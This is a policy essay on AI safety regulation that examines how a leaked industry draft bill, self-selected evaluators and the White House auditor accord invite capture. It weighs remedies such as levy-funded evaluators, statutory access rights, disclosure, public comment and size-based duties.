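People who accept every argument for AI safety work should still care about the motives of those who write the rules, because even a real danger leaves them many choices. The draft, for example, lists three sources of catastrophe that would justify blocking a model. Amodei's September essay also names serious economic disruption as a risk, but the draft's blocking power does not cover it. There are good reasons to keep safety law narrow, but a company that sells software to replace office workers has an obvious reason to prefer that list, and the people whose jobs are at stake had no part in writing it.

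Who chooses the tester matters just as much. Suppose ten evaluators are available, and their chances of spotting a particular flaw range in equal steps from 50% to 95%. If an official assigned one at random, it would catch the flaw about 72% of the time. If the company picked the most lenient one, that would fall to 50%, even if nobody took a bribe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that auditors under the draft would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

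The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, but a developer could still decide whether to renew the contract based on those results. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a client, and reporting a serious problem creates a 40% chance of losing that client for five years, reporting the problem costs the evaluator $4 million on average.

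The argument for distrust is stronger against an institution than against a published argument. A reader can check a published argument for mistakes now, but an institution will make hundreds of decisions that nobody can foresee, many of them on confidential evidence. The public therefore has to judge in advance what the people in charge will want, and their incentives are among the best evidence available.

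Excluding the companies altogether would also cause problems. They have the models, the training data and the records of what went wrong, and they employ many of the most experienced safety researchers. Legislators who refused to hear from them might write a test that every model passes, or ban a technique that makes models safer. The best independent evidence about Anthropic's progress came from METR, which got it by working inside the company.

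But a company can supply evidence without choosing who evaluates it. Courts hear from a defendant's engineers because nobody else knows how the machine worked, and they don't let the defendant pick the jury. The draft's problems came largely from confusing these roles. Anthropic's experience with automated research probably improved the provisions that Hashim praised, but it didn't justify letting developers select their own evaluators.

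### METR and the Accord's auditors

Karpf quotes the writer S. E. Gyges, who says METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Karpf adds that AI safety is a very small world.

METR's record partly rebuts the charge of capture, because an organisation that Anthropic controlled would hardly have published such critical reviews of the company's risk report. The objection that METR has too few staff is fair, since its small team was examining a company worth over a trillion dollars. Gyges is also right that METR lacked authority, because it could examine only what Anthropic allowed.

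METR's reviews are therefore useful evidence, and they give readers good reason to change their minds about Anthropic. But METR is not a regulator. Its reviews don't give anyone the power to stop a release, and it has never claimed that they do. Karpf is right to see a danger that a company or a legislator will cite the reviews as proof that a regulator is unnecessary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, extends outside checks to companies that had not asked for them. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Meta's chief executive opposes a slowdown and Nvidia's has played down the risks, so the arrangement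 would be hard to describe as Anthropic's scheme against its rivals.

But it has some of the same weaknesses as the draft bill. The commitments are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor who starts in December will have no common standard to apply, and a company that wants an easy audit can use that month to find a lenient auditor.

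### Remedies that don't depend on good intentions

One way to judge a remedy is to assume that the company recommending it cares only about money. If the remedy would still protect the public, nobody needs to decide whether the company is sincere.

#### Independent money

A government could charge every AI company a levy, put the money in a public fund and let officials assign the evaluators. A greedy company could not then reward a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one. The levy could also remove much of the barrier to small companies. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million and a startup with $4 million would pay $4,000, far less than the $2 million a fixed-price audit might cost.

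Companies could still lobby to shrink the fund, and they could still hire its best people. Barring evaluators from joining a company for, say, two years after assessing it would reduce the hiring problem. But it would also put off good applicants unless the fund paid well. This again raises Karpf's question about salaries, though in a form that a legislature can answer.

#### A legal right to look

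Evaluators with a statutory right of access would not have to fear losing it after a harsh report. The law could also let them tell the public whenever a company withheld something important, as METR's agreement with Anthropic did. These rules would constrain a selfish company as long as the penalties were much larger than SB 53's.

Giving outsiders access to a model would create some risk, because hackers might steal it from anyone allowed to inspect it. A government would have to vet evaluators and decide which findings stay secret. Officials can abuse secrecy too, so a court or a legislative committee should be able to review what they withhold.

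#### Disclosure

The draft bill shows why disclosure is useful, even though it was disclosed by accident. Anthropic had shown the text privately to a few offices. Within three days of Politico publishing it, lawyers and advocates had found the self-certified evaluators and the one-sided instruction to judges, and Anthropic had promised changes. A rule that companies must publish any legislative text they give to lawmakers would make such disclosure routine. Companies could avoid the rule by making their suggestions in conversation, so it would reveal only part of their influence.

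Disclosure also depends on someone having the time and knowledge to read what companies publish. It worked in October because people who care a great deal about AI safety read a bill closely. An equally bad clause in a technical standard might go unnoticed.

#### Public comment

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider comments before making it final. Critics worry about *information capture*, in which companies submit so much technical material that they control what regulators know. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

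They found nearly the opposite. The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
| Individuals | 0.62 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

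This is encouraging about the written evidence regulators receive, and it weakens the claim that only companies can inform them. But citation counts don't measure the quality of the citations or whether anyone acted on them. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' own rate, so some of industry's evidence reaches regulators through them. Tran and colleagues also review earlier research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may cite little in a public comment because it expects to make its case in private.

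Public comment also requires a rule to comment on. Anthropic's draft would have stopped Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators, so the universities could not have submitted their citations through public comment on that subject.

#### Duties that depend on size

Exempting small developers addresses the complaint that fixed costs keep out rivals. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter rules for companies that are not at the frontier. Anthropic's June framework set thresholds by the computing power used in training. It provided for a review at least once a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on what a model can do.

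A selfish company has less to gain from a rule that exempts its weakest competitors, though it could still try to set the threshold just below its closest rival. The yearly review would give it repeated chances to lobby, but the review is necessary because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. A threshold that spares startups in 2026 might by 2030 also spare a company whose model can help someone make a virus. Thresholds based on capability would avoid that, but somebody would have to test the small company's model to determine whether it is below the threshold. If a public fund paid for that test, the startup could prove that it was exempt without going bankrupt.
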